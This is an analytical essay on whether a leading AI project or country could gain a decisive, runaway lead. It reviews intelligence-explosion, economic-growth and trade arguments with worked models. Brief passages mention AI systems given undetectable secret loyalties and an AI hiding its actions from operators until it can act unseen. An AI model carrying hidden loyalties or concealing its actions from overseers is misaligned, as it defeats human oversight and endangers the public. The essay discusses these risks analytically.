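A company that keeps its best model secret gives up the revenue from selling access to it. During an intelligence explosion it might accept that loss, because serving customers takes up chips that could be running AI researchers. It might also release a weaker model to keep its income. In either case, very few people would control the best system. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive with exclusive access to such a system could use it to build secret loyalties that nobody else could detect into AI systems. Forethought considers the danger greatest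 when one project is far more capable than its competitors.

Several people close to the industry take the software loop seriously. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and others describe AI-driven research producing superintelligence in 2027. They drew on trends, war games and experience at OpenAI. They estimated that AI as good as the best human programmers would make AI research about 5 times as fast, and that AI as good as the best human researchers would make software progress 417 times as fast. Their central forecast is faster than about 80 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's simulated outcomes.

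Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). In August 2026, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI and others to automate AI research, and reported that people building AI feared progress would soon accelerate violently.

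### Whether followers would automate too

Booth's account is also a problem for this view. If several companies are trying to automate AI research at once, the second may succeed soon after the first. If it succeeds one month later, an eightfold speed-up would put the leader four months of ordinary progress ahead, which is too little to count as a runaway lead.

Grace observes that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world should therefore be improving about as fast, which is a general reason to expect followers to be close behind the leader. Companies also sell AI that speeds up research well before AI can do all of the research, so a follower can use the leader's public model to improve its own. The follower loses that help only if the leader starts withholding its best models.

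Bostrom answered that a follower can be close behind and still be too late. Suppose every project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, but the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. For those three months, the leader has a superintelligence while the follower still depends mostly on human effort.

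The example works because the six-month lead is longer than the three-month final stage. With a one-month lead, the follower would pass the crossover two months before the leader finished and would reach superintelligence a month after it. Yudkowsky imagines an even closer race, in which a late surge turns a seven-day lead into a wide gap. For seven days to be worth three years of ordinary progress, AI would have to advance about 156 times as fast as usual. At the highest initial speed-up in the Forethought simulation, a seven-day lead is worth less than four months of ordinary progress. A close race therefore produces a wide gap only if progress becomes far faster than that, at least briefly.

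A follower that falls far enough behind might also lose the ability to copy the leader. Bostrom compared such a follower to a racing cyclist who drops so far back that the riders in front no longer shield him from the wind. If the leader's newest methods depend on a dozen earlier discoveries, a follower that lacks those discoveries won't gain much by learning about the newest one. This could keep a large gap open, but the leader has to open the gap first, while its methods are still similar enough to everyone else's to copy.

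The leader could instead use the months when it is ahead to sabotage its rivals' projects or, as Yudkowsky suggests, shut them down. The lead then wouldn't need to last, if it is large enough for this to work.

Surprise would make such a move easier. In the discussion of Grace's commentary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they caught most of the world unprepared. He thought clearer communication could make this much less likely. Companies now talk openly about automating AI research, so rivals and governments have had warning. They may still not recognise an intelligence explosion in time, since CSET expects that one could be hard to detect or rule out in advance because people with different assumptions interpret the same data differently.

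Even a leader that keeps its methods secret can lose them all at once if someone steals the model that does its research. A thief with enough chips to run that model gets the equivalent of the leader's entire research staff, while a spy in a conventional laboratory gets documents and perhaps a recruit or two.

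## The view that money, chips and wide use are enough

A stolen model is of little use without the chips to run it. Rivals may copy a leader's methods within months, but they can't copy its data centres, power stations or customers, and a leader that earns more can keep adding to all of these. Some researchers therefore think a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 its R1 model seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American controls on chip exports. R1 narrowed the gap between the two countries' best models, but not the gap in how widely their economies use AI or how much hardware they own.

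80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that feedback loops running through money and factories could take five to 20 years to transform the world, while those running through better algorithms might take a few months.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, applies the argument to countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. An economy can build more machines but not more workers, which limits how fast it can grow. Once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises output and lets it build still more.

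Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. Growth could therefore be fast without AI that improves AI. But fast growth enlarges a lead only if the growth exponent p is above 1, and robots that build more robots at a steady pace give a p of exactly 1. Davidson expects p to be higher because this feedback loop would add to older ones, such as richer countries paying for more research. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

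The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would need to produce more than half before it could outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise its share that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of one quarter can't grow eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from one third to eight thirds, its share would be 73 per cent. China could also pass one half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

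A bloc that passes half of world output must still grow a great deal to gain a decisive lead. In Davidson's equation, with p set to 2, a bloc that starts with 55 per cent of world output has 76 per cent once its own output has grown tenfold, and 96 per cent once it has grown a hundredfold. If output doubles every 30 years, a hundredfold rise takes two centuries. The argument therefore matters only if economies start to double every couple of years or faster. Davidson thinks that doubling in weeks may eventually be possible.

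No country can do this alone at present, because each depends on others for essential goods. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. Shares of world output stay the same, so a country with more than half can still outgrow the rest. This result depends on the losses being equal. If the United States had 60 per cent of world output and fell to a third of its former output while everyone else fell only to a half, the two sides would produce the same amount. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible, in which the leader would grow more slowly for a while but never shrink. Because it could stop trading, the leader might also win trade terms that preserved its lead.

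Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing that more computation at the answering stage improved the results. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Keeping physical products secret looks even less realistic, since a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

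The leader's own companies would also want to spread its technology. AI that can design robots is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of these are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in existing German factories. The first robots, and the next generation they build, would then be in Germany. Davidson leaves open whether the German firms would keep most of the gains. They might if several American companies competed for the work, but American companies might instead use their profits to buy the factories, in which case production would spread around the world while the income flowed to one country.

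Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. An American-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian countries by extending its controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government might also make that effort.

People might hesitate to join a bloc because some of its members could later exclude the rest. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

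Others might still catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. The leader could prevent this by being the first to take resources that nobody owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that claimed 90 per cent of the solar system could keep that share permanently. A country with 60 per cent would extend its lead only if moving first let it claim more than 60 per cent of the solar system, and Davidson doesn't settle whether it could.

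### Adding the loops together

In Davidson's argument, a country's output is a single quantity that feeds its own growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) covers several kinds of research at once. Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

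Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to AI development. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration simplifies to

s + y·(t + d + e) > 1

Here s is the strength of the software loop when compute and data stay fixed. It equals r in the earlier research equation when AI does all the research. The elasticity y is the percentage by which output, meaning either a country's GDP or one firm's revenue, rises when AI capability rises by one per cent. Capability eventually rises by t per cent with one per cent more training compute, by d per cent with one per cent more data, and by e per cent with one per cent more compute for running experiments and AI researchers.

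Cunningham and colleagues group these terms into three channels. The software loop contributes s. Spending on larger training runs and more data contributes y·(t + d), and spending on research compute contributes y·e.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5, y is 0.4, and t, d and e are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The software loop then contributes 0.5, training compute 0.2, data 0.12 and research compute 0.24. These add up to 1.06, so progress keeps accelerating, although no single loop could sustain this alone. If extra data stopped helping, the sum would fall to 0.94 and the acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

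A developer could keep accelerating without the software loop. If y·(t + d) is above 1, larger training runs and more data bring in enough money to pay for ever faster expansion, even if nobody improves the algorithms.

Nobody has measured the whole sum. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put the software loop below 1 for now, and they leave the estimate with economic loops to future work. They find little direct evidence on y for a whole economy because AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small. For a single firm, y could include money from investors who expect later revenue.

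The condition also assumes that chips and data accumulate in proportion to output, so that doubling a firm's income doubles the rate at which it adds chips. This is reasonable for a firm whose orders are too small to affect the price of chips, but less so when every AI company is trying to buy the same chips.

A sum above 1 also doesn't guarantee anyone a growing lead, because rivals may accelerate too. To extend its lead, an actor has to capture most of the gains from its own AI. A firm may have an advantage in this because it can win customers from rivals with a slightly better model, so its revenue can respond to capability much more strongly than GDP does. But its customers may leave just as quickly for the next model.

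In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5 per cent of work in other sectors is automated too. A little automation elsewhere can matter a lot when the feedback loop in software research is already strong. The simulation doesn't test whether money and data would be enough without automated software research.

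### Gaps in technology, use and hardware

Sytsma models one economy's lead over another, assuming that AI can already replace human workers at every task. The model therefore assumes AI well beyond today's, even when it leaves out an intelligence explosion. If human workers remained important, wider use of AI would add less to output, and the feedback loops that depend on it would be weaker.

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap X is how much more productive the leader's methods make each unit of labour, human or AI. The deployment gap Z is how much more AI expands the leader's effective workforce, and the hardware gap H is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the two are level, 0.7 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. If investment responds quickly and hardware is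 plentiful, the income gap is X + Z. A leader with methods that make labour twice as productive and an effective workforce three times as large then has six times the income.

The leader starts with temporary advantages. Once these have faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps follow these equations:

yearly change in X = λx·X + β·Z

yearly change in Z = ρ·X + λz·Z

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. At −0.15, the gap halves in 4.6 years. The table gives every symbol, the range Sytsma used in simulations, and the values in an example called the "stable gap".

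| Symbol | Meaning | Range | "Stable gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Technology gap's own growth (positive) or decay (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | Deployment gap's own decay | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | Hardware gap's own decay | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
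| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |

When λx and λz are both negative, the gaps would close if use and technology didn't affect each other. They widen instead if

β·ρ > λx·λz

This is the deployment flywheel, Sytsma's version of the data loop. In the stable-gap example, β·ρ (0.08) exceeds λx·λz (0.0225), so the lead grows. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of about 2.7 (0.4/0.15), which can in turn sustain a technology gap of about 3.6. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the gap by about 3.6 (0.08/0.0225).

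Hardware counts as scarce in this model when the leader's deployment gap is larger than its hardware gap. A shortage that affected both economies equally wouldn't count. When hardware is scarce, τ slows further deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run. H therefore replaces Z in the technology equation and in the income gap, which becomes X + H. The hardware gap follows

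yearly change in H = μ·(X + H) + λh·H

and the lead widens if

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

In this version of the investment loop, extra hardware improves the technology by allowing wider use. With the stable-gap values, the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the right side is −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015. Each trip round the loop leaves two thirds of the gap, so the lead shrinks.

The derivation in Sytsma's appendix confirms this result. For the gaps to close, it also requires λx + λh + μ to be negative and τ to be larger than λz. The stable-gap values meet both requirements. Slow investment doesn't change the result, because the same comparison between β·μ and λx·(λh + μ) applies.

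The lead shrinks very slowly, though. With these values, the equations imply that the gap eventually takes about 32 years to halve, so a follower could spend two decades catching up and still have most of the gap left to close.

The result for plentiful hardware also may not last. If the lead kept growing at these values, the deployment gap would become more than three times the hardware gap. Hardware would then be scarce, and under the scarce-hardware equations the lead would shrink. The flywheel can start a lead, but the leader has to keep buying enough hardware to sustain it.

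A fairly small change would make the hardware loop strong enough for the same economy to pull away. The technology gap would have to take more than 6.9 years to halve by itself, instead of 4.6, which would put λx above −0.10.

### A hundredfold gap in half the simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from the ranges in the table. The simulations cover temporary advantages lasting between three months and two years, with either fast or slow investment. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years.

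| Initial advantage | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

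If the leader and follower start with equal incomes, the leader's has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to be a hundred times larger after 20 years. The "gap widens" category also includes much milder outcomes. In the runs that diverge but don't reach a hundredfold gap, the leader's income is on average only about 30 per cent higher in year 20. A longer initial advantage makes extreme gaps more common but barely changes how many runs converge, because convergence depends on the strength of the loops.

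Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold technology gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) have a positive λx, which means that better technology directly speeds up the growth of the gap. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop produces 80 of the other 82 runs, and the flywheel produces two. The median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Sytsma also finds that a follower can interrupt the gap's growth much more easily when there is no intelligence explosion.

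The high proportion of diverging runs comes largely from the range Sytsma chose for λx, so these shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five runs in eight. All of those runs diverge by construction, because when λx is positive, the right-hand side of each condition is zero or negative, and any positive feedback on the left exceeds it.

The chance of a hundredfold gap depends heavily on whether λx is positive, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing. About 2,500 runs should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78 per cent, reach a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so do, which is between 5 and 6 per cent. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 20 per cent chance and accepted everything else in the model would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent, compared with 51 per cent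 in the simulations.

The upper limit on λx rests on a debatable step. Sytsma starts from a Forethought estimate that automated AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. The calculation assumes that half of that progress matters for technology quality and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after rivals copy it. The result is roughly 0.5, the amount by which the leader's technology would pull ahead each year on a logarithmic scale. A gap growing by that amount each year grows at a constant speed. But when 0.5 is used as the value of λx, the gap grows faster as it gets larger. The two growth rates are equal only when X is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Above that point, the gap in the model grows faster than the estimate supports.

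There is even less evidence for β and ρ. Sytsma says that such effects have no empirical precedent and deliberately gives both parameters a wide range, from 0 to 1. Values in the upper part of that range imply very strong effects. Even if β is only 0.5, when wider use of AI gives an economy twice its rival's effective workforce, its technology improves by 41 per cent a year relative to the rival's, before any copying. With λx and λz at their most negative, a random choice of β and ρ still satisfies the flywheel condition about 65 per cent of the time. In the simulations, the flywheel rarely produces a hundredfold gap because hardware runs short, not because the chosen values make it weak.

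Some runs also start with a large lead. With fast investment and average values, a 24-month initial advantage creates roughly a sevenfold income gap before any feedback. The model can then multiply such a gap very quickly because it applies constant growth rates to logarithms. A diverging lead eventually tends to take as long to grow from fourfold to sixteenfold as it took to grow from twofold to fourfold, and as long again to reach 256-fold. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap could settle at a large but finite size.

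The model leaves out trade in goods and services between the leader and the follower, as well as third countries and alliances. Yet trade is the main reason Davidson doubts that one country could keep its technology to itself. The equations require income, hardware and know-how to stay in one economy, but they don't if German factories build the leader's robots.

The speed of copying may matter most. At the fastest decay rate in Sytsma's range for technology, −0.30, the gap takes 2.3 years to halve by itself. If it halved in six months, the decay rate λx would be about −1.39. With the other stable-gap values unchanged, β would then have to be nearly 2.8, far above the simulations' maximum of 1, for the hardware loop to widen the lead. But the technology gap covers all of an economy's methods of production, and a follower that copies an AI model in months may still need years to reorganise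 its firms around it.

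## The view that nobody stays far ahead

Sceptics of a runaway lead mostly accept that AI could speed up progress a lot, but they expect many companies and countries to speed up together, because ideas, goods and money move between them.

### Progress in many small pieces

Hanson has defended this view since 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated what Yudkowsky calls "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of it as a local jump in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson accepted that growth could be fast but disputed that the jump would be local. He thought history gave some reason to watch for a change that made the world economy grow 100 to 1,000 times as fast, doubling in between two months and five days instead of about 15 years.

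Hanson argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of specialised pieces of software. A project therefore has no single component it can improve to raise intelligence overall. He compared people who believe in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

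Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most about how much depends on an AI's basic design. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into design could make an AI vastly better. Hanson thought most of the value lay in accumulated detail, which developers can buy, sell and share. He imagined a project that found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its AI's effectiveness, for a total gain of about a millionfold. But humanity is roughly ten billion people, so an AI that started out as effective as one person would need about 33 such insights to match everyone combined, and its developer would have to keep them all secret.

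Copying weakens this argument. A project with enough chips to run a million copies of its AI gets the same factor of a million without any insight, although that many chips cost a great deal.

Hanson gives fifteen arguments against a local explosion in *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He argues, for example, that high-level design had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research, that better algorithms seem to follow better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the idea, but agrees with a reader that Hanson's evidence is much weaker than his wording suggests.

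Language models have since provided some evidence for both sides. One training run produces a model that can write code, translate and discuss law, so one improvement in training can help with many tasks at once. That fits badly with the idea that AI improves through separate improvements to thousands of pieces. But Hanson also insisted that AI would need huge amounts of accumulated content, and these models do learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it available to every developer. In 2014 he thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which was far too pessimistic.

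In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, improve abilities across the board, or stay secret inside one project for long. A runaway AI would require all three. He put the chance of his scenario well below one per cent, but that scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically and its owners not to notice, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance that a company simply gets far ahead.

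Secrecy is the easiest of the three to arrange. Hanson pointed out that if an explosion took two years and others noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. A modern AI company can also keep its methods and best model secret even when the public knows the company exists, so outsiders know whom to watch but not how far ahead the company is.

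Yudkowsky also noted that it is much easier to argue that AI systems won't pull away from one another than that they won't all pull away from humans. Hanson's case, if correct, makes a single winner unlikely, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that humans will keep up.

### A weaker version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argued that a slightly worse version of almost anything people want to build is easier to build and nearly as useful, so somebody will build that version first. Before there is AI that could transform the world overnight, many people should therefore already be using AI that transforms it over several years.

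Christiano turned this view into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore reach about 19 per cent a year before it reached 100 per cent. Even 19 per cent is extraordinarily fast, but this path would give rivals time to respond, using AI almost as good as the leader's. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

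Human evolution is a difficult case for Christiano's view, because a modest change to an ape's brain eventually led to spaceships. He answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and scientific ability came as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so he expects them to find the useful intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has forerunners but denied that they have nearly as much effect as the breakthrough itself. For example, no earlier company with 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon now has a tenth of its market value. Some abilities matter only once they are complete. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators, for instance, has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before it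 acts.

Yudkowsky also thought human evolution showed that some small design changes bring a very broad gain in ability. He thought Christiano had explained why AI might develop differently but had not shown that it would.

Even if Christiano is right about the weaker versions, they keep rivals close only if those rivals own them or can use them. A company can move smoothly through every intermediate stage and still be months ahead at each one. If progress is faster than exponential, that fixed delay becomes a growing gap in capability. Christiano's argument is strongest against a project that starts from obscurity, and weaker against a company that already leads and stops selling its best model.

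### The cost of cutting oneself off

Trade is another problem for a leader that wants to keep its AI to itself. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives trade as the first objection to the idea that the largest economy would grow fastest, because that idea makes sense only if each country's growth depends on its own output.

Suppose a company produces one per cent of world output and makes deals that add another one per cent of world output to each side. The company doubles in size, while everyone else grows by about one per cent. If the company already produced half of world output, the same deals would enlarge both sides by two per cent. A small actor can therefore grow much faster than the rest of the world by trading with it, but this advantage disappears as the actor gets bigger. If all its growth came from deals that split the gains equally, its share would approach one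 half but never pass it.

The fast-growing East Asian economies of the late twentieth century also grew faster than the rest of the world while they were catching up, then slowed once their incomes were close to those of other rich countries.

An actor that refuses to trade avoids the limit but loses the gains from trade. Hanson had made this point in 1999 about futurists in general, who he thought kept imagining self-sufficient space colonies, factories and machines. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade become even more capable.

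The equal split matters a great deal, because a company that sells something nobody else can make may keep most of the gains. If it kept three quarters of them, its share would approach three quarters. It could also sell access to its AI without revealing how the AI works, as Google sells advertising on a search engine whose algorithms it keeps private. Rivals can still gain some of the AI's ability by training their own models on its answers, and competition between several sellers would push the price down.

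An AI might also need fewer trading partners. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of Autarky*, a discussion of Hanson's essay, argued that a fast AI would find it far easier to copy itself than to bring slow humans up to speed. Copies could replace programmers, lawyers and consultants but not a chip factory, so an isolated company would have to make do with the chips it had. That may matter little during a few months of software research, but over ten years it would probably be ruinous. The trade argument is therefore much stronger against the investment loop than against the software loop.

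### Adoption takes longer than invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect adoption, the last of these steps, to limit how fast AI changes the economy. When factories switched from steam to electricity, owners needed decades to get the full benefit because they had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

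Slow adoption gives followers time to catch up. If a typical firm takes ten years to reorganise itself around AI, and a rival can match the leader's model in one, the rival can still compete for most of the money. The leader may keep some customers who don't want to reorganise twice.

But an AI company can use its own model for AI research before hospitals or banks adopt it. Slow adoption mainly holds back the investment and data loops, which depend on customers.

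Institutional delay also creates a problem for Christiano, who expects weaker AI to change the world before stronger AI arrives. In an exchange with him, Yudkowsky pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. If institutions delay weaker AI this much, the economy might look fairly normal until someone builds an AI that can get round them. A sceptic who relies on both arguments has to explain how AI can spread slowly through the economy and still leave everyone well equipped when the strongest systems appear.

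### Kokotajlo's argument for a gradual winner

Some people who don't expect a sudden explosion still think one project could gain a decisive lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued for this using Christiano's own picture of the future, which Kokotajlo had heard him describe as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project in such a future would become able to take over the world if it chose.

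The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. Kokotajlo thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910, and that several times since 1700 one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. By this argument, if a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when everything moves 10 times as fast, and a 0.3-year lead when it moves 100 times as fast.

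One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 could not have supplied its tanks. Another noted that the 30-year figure came from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, or about 17 doublings away from matching it. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to conquest, because Hernán Cortés took Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth.

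Kokotajlo then explained how one project could get so far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. He imagined projects that can publish each discovery or keep it private. Say there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 60 private ones, and ten rivals have 50 each. The rivals have 500 private ideas between them, but none can see the others'. The leader can use 1,060 ideas and each rival only 1,050. If having more ideas speeds up research, the gap grows.

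Hoarding works only if the secrets don't leak and the money lasts. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because people and institutions would not become 10 to 100 times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. DeepMind was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year, so a project could perhaps run on investors' money for five years.

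Kokotajlo then imagined the leading companies becoming secretive. In this scenario, the best company is a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months. The essay equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, the correct figure is 5 to 50 years. By Kokotajlo's 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

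#### Christiano's objections

Christiano replied in the comments that the model left out trade in private ideas. Companies license their inventions to others and spend the income on developing more. If the ten rivals in the example license their ideas to one another, each can use 1,500 ideas, more than the leader's 1,060. The leader can buy access too, but it needs something to sell in return.

Christiano also thought that AI progress comes mostly from compute, energy, data and other software, rather than from a few brilliant people talking to one another. A project has to get those inputs from the wider economy. AI projects in 2019 could do without customers because they made little that customers wanted. Once their technology became really valuable, he expected those that sold it to grow much faster than those that didn't. A project with more compute than everyone else put together would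 account for so much of the world's spending that he would call it a coalition of states.

Kokotajlo thought investors might still fund a project through the few years that mattered. Another commenter objected that in a booming economy, the people rich enough to fund the leading project one year will be relatively poor a few years later unless their money grows too. If output doubles every year, a fund that stays the same size will see its share of output fall to an eighth of what it was after three years. Kokotajlo accepted the point but suggested that a government could tax the boom and spend the revenue on a secret project.

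The two held fairly similar views about governments. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. But he doubted that a company could do the same.

#### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains that the original essay confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. This flaw, which none of the commenters noticed, made Kokotajlo give up the argument.

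If the leader is 30 ideas ahead and its rival gains ten ideas a year, the rival needs three years to reach the leader's current position. If public research speeds up and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, it needs less than four months to gain those 30 ideas. The leader would need 300 private ideas to stay three years ahead. The 2019 essay assumed the lead stayed at three years while the world sped up tenfold, so it counted the lead as 30 years of progress at the old rate. If the lead stays at 30 ideas instead, it shrinks to less than four months, which is still only three years of progress at the old rate.

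Kokotajlo's review compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own research, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Similarly, in Burtsev's model of connected labs, research that helps everyone speeds up progress without widening the gap.

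Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. This is nearly the opposite of what the essay had argued. When one reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas, which doesn't shrink when everyone speeds up, Kokotajlo said it might.

Kokotajlo still thought that faster progress shortens the lead needed for world domination, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. Kokotajlo also thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though the review gives no calculation for this figure. The review also suggests that a company need not defeat a government in war if it can gain control of one through lobbying and other political influence, helped by its technology.

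The share of progress that a project makes for itself therefore matters more than the overall speed of progress. That share could rise sharply if the leading company automated its research, stopped publishing and stopped selling its best models. Shared progress would still help everyone, but most of the leader's acceleration would then come from its own research, so correcting for shared progress would reduce its estimated lead much less.

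### When the loop itself weakens

Sceptics also doubt that any project can keep speeding up its own progress, since ideas get harder to find and more thinking doesn't supply more chips, electricity, fresh data or time for experiments. Hanson objected that anyone can build a model of runaway growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything that slows them down. In real economies, dozens of factors change together, several of them speeding one another up, yet the result is usually steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

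The best reply is that AI progress increases the supply of researchers even as it makes further research harder, and some of those researchers can work on using scarce chips and data more efficiently. Past economies could not turn their output into more researchers nearly as fast, so their steady growth is an uncertain guide to AI progress. Even if the feedback from better AI to faster research is weak, the race may not be close, since a leader with permanently more compute can stay well ahead while everyone's progress slows.

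## Whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up

The software loop can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if the returns to software research, r, are above 1. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it by comparing past growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort.

Suppose efficiency doubles every year while effort quadruples. Each doubling of effort has produced half a doubling of efficiency, so r is 0.5. If effort doubled only once every two years, r would be 2. Both growth rates are hard to measure, and the best estimates of r are close to 1, where a small error can change the conclusion about whether AI research speeds itself up.

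### What past research implies

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that ideas get harder to find in most industries.

Even if each improvement takes more work than the last, r can be above 1. For example, if a product doubles in quality every two years while the research behind it doubles every ten, r is 5. The record of other industries is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't give a value of r for software.

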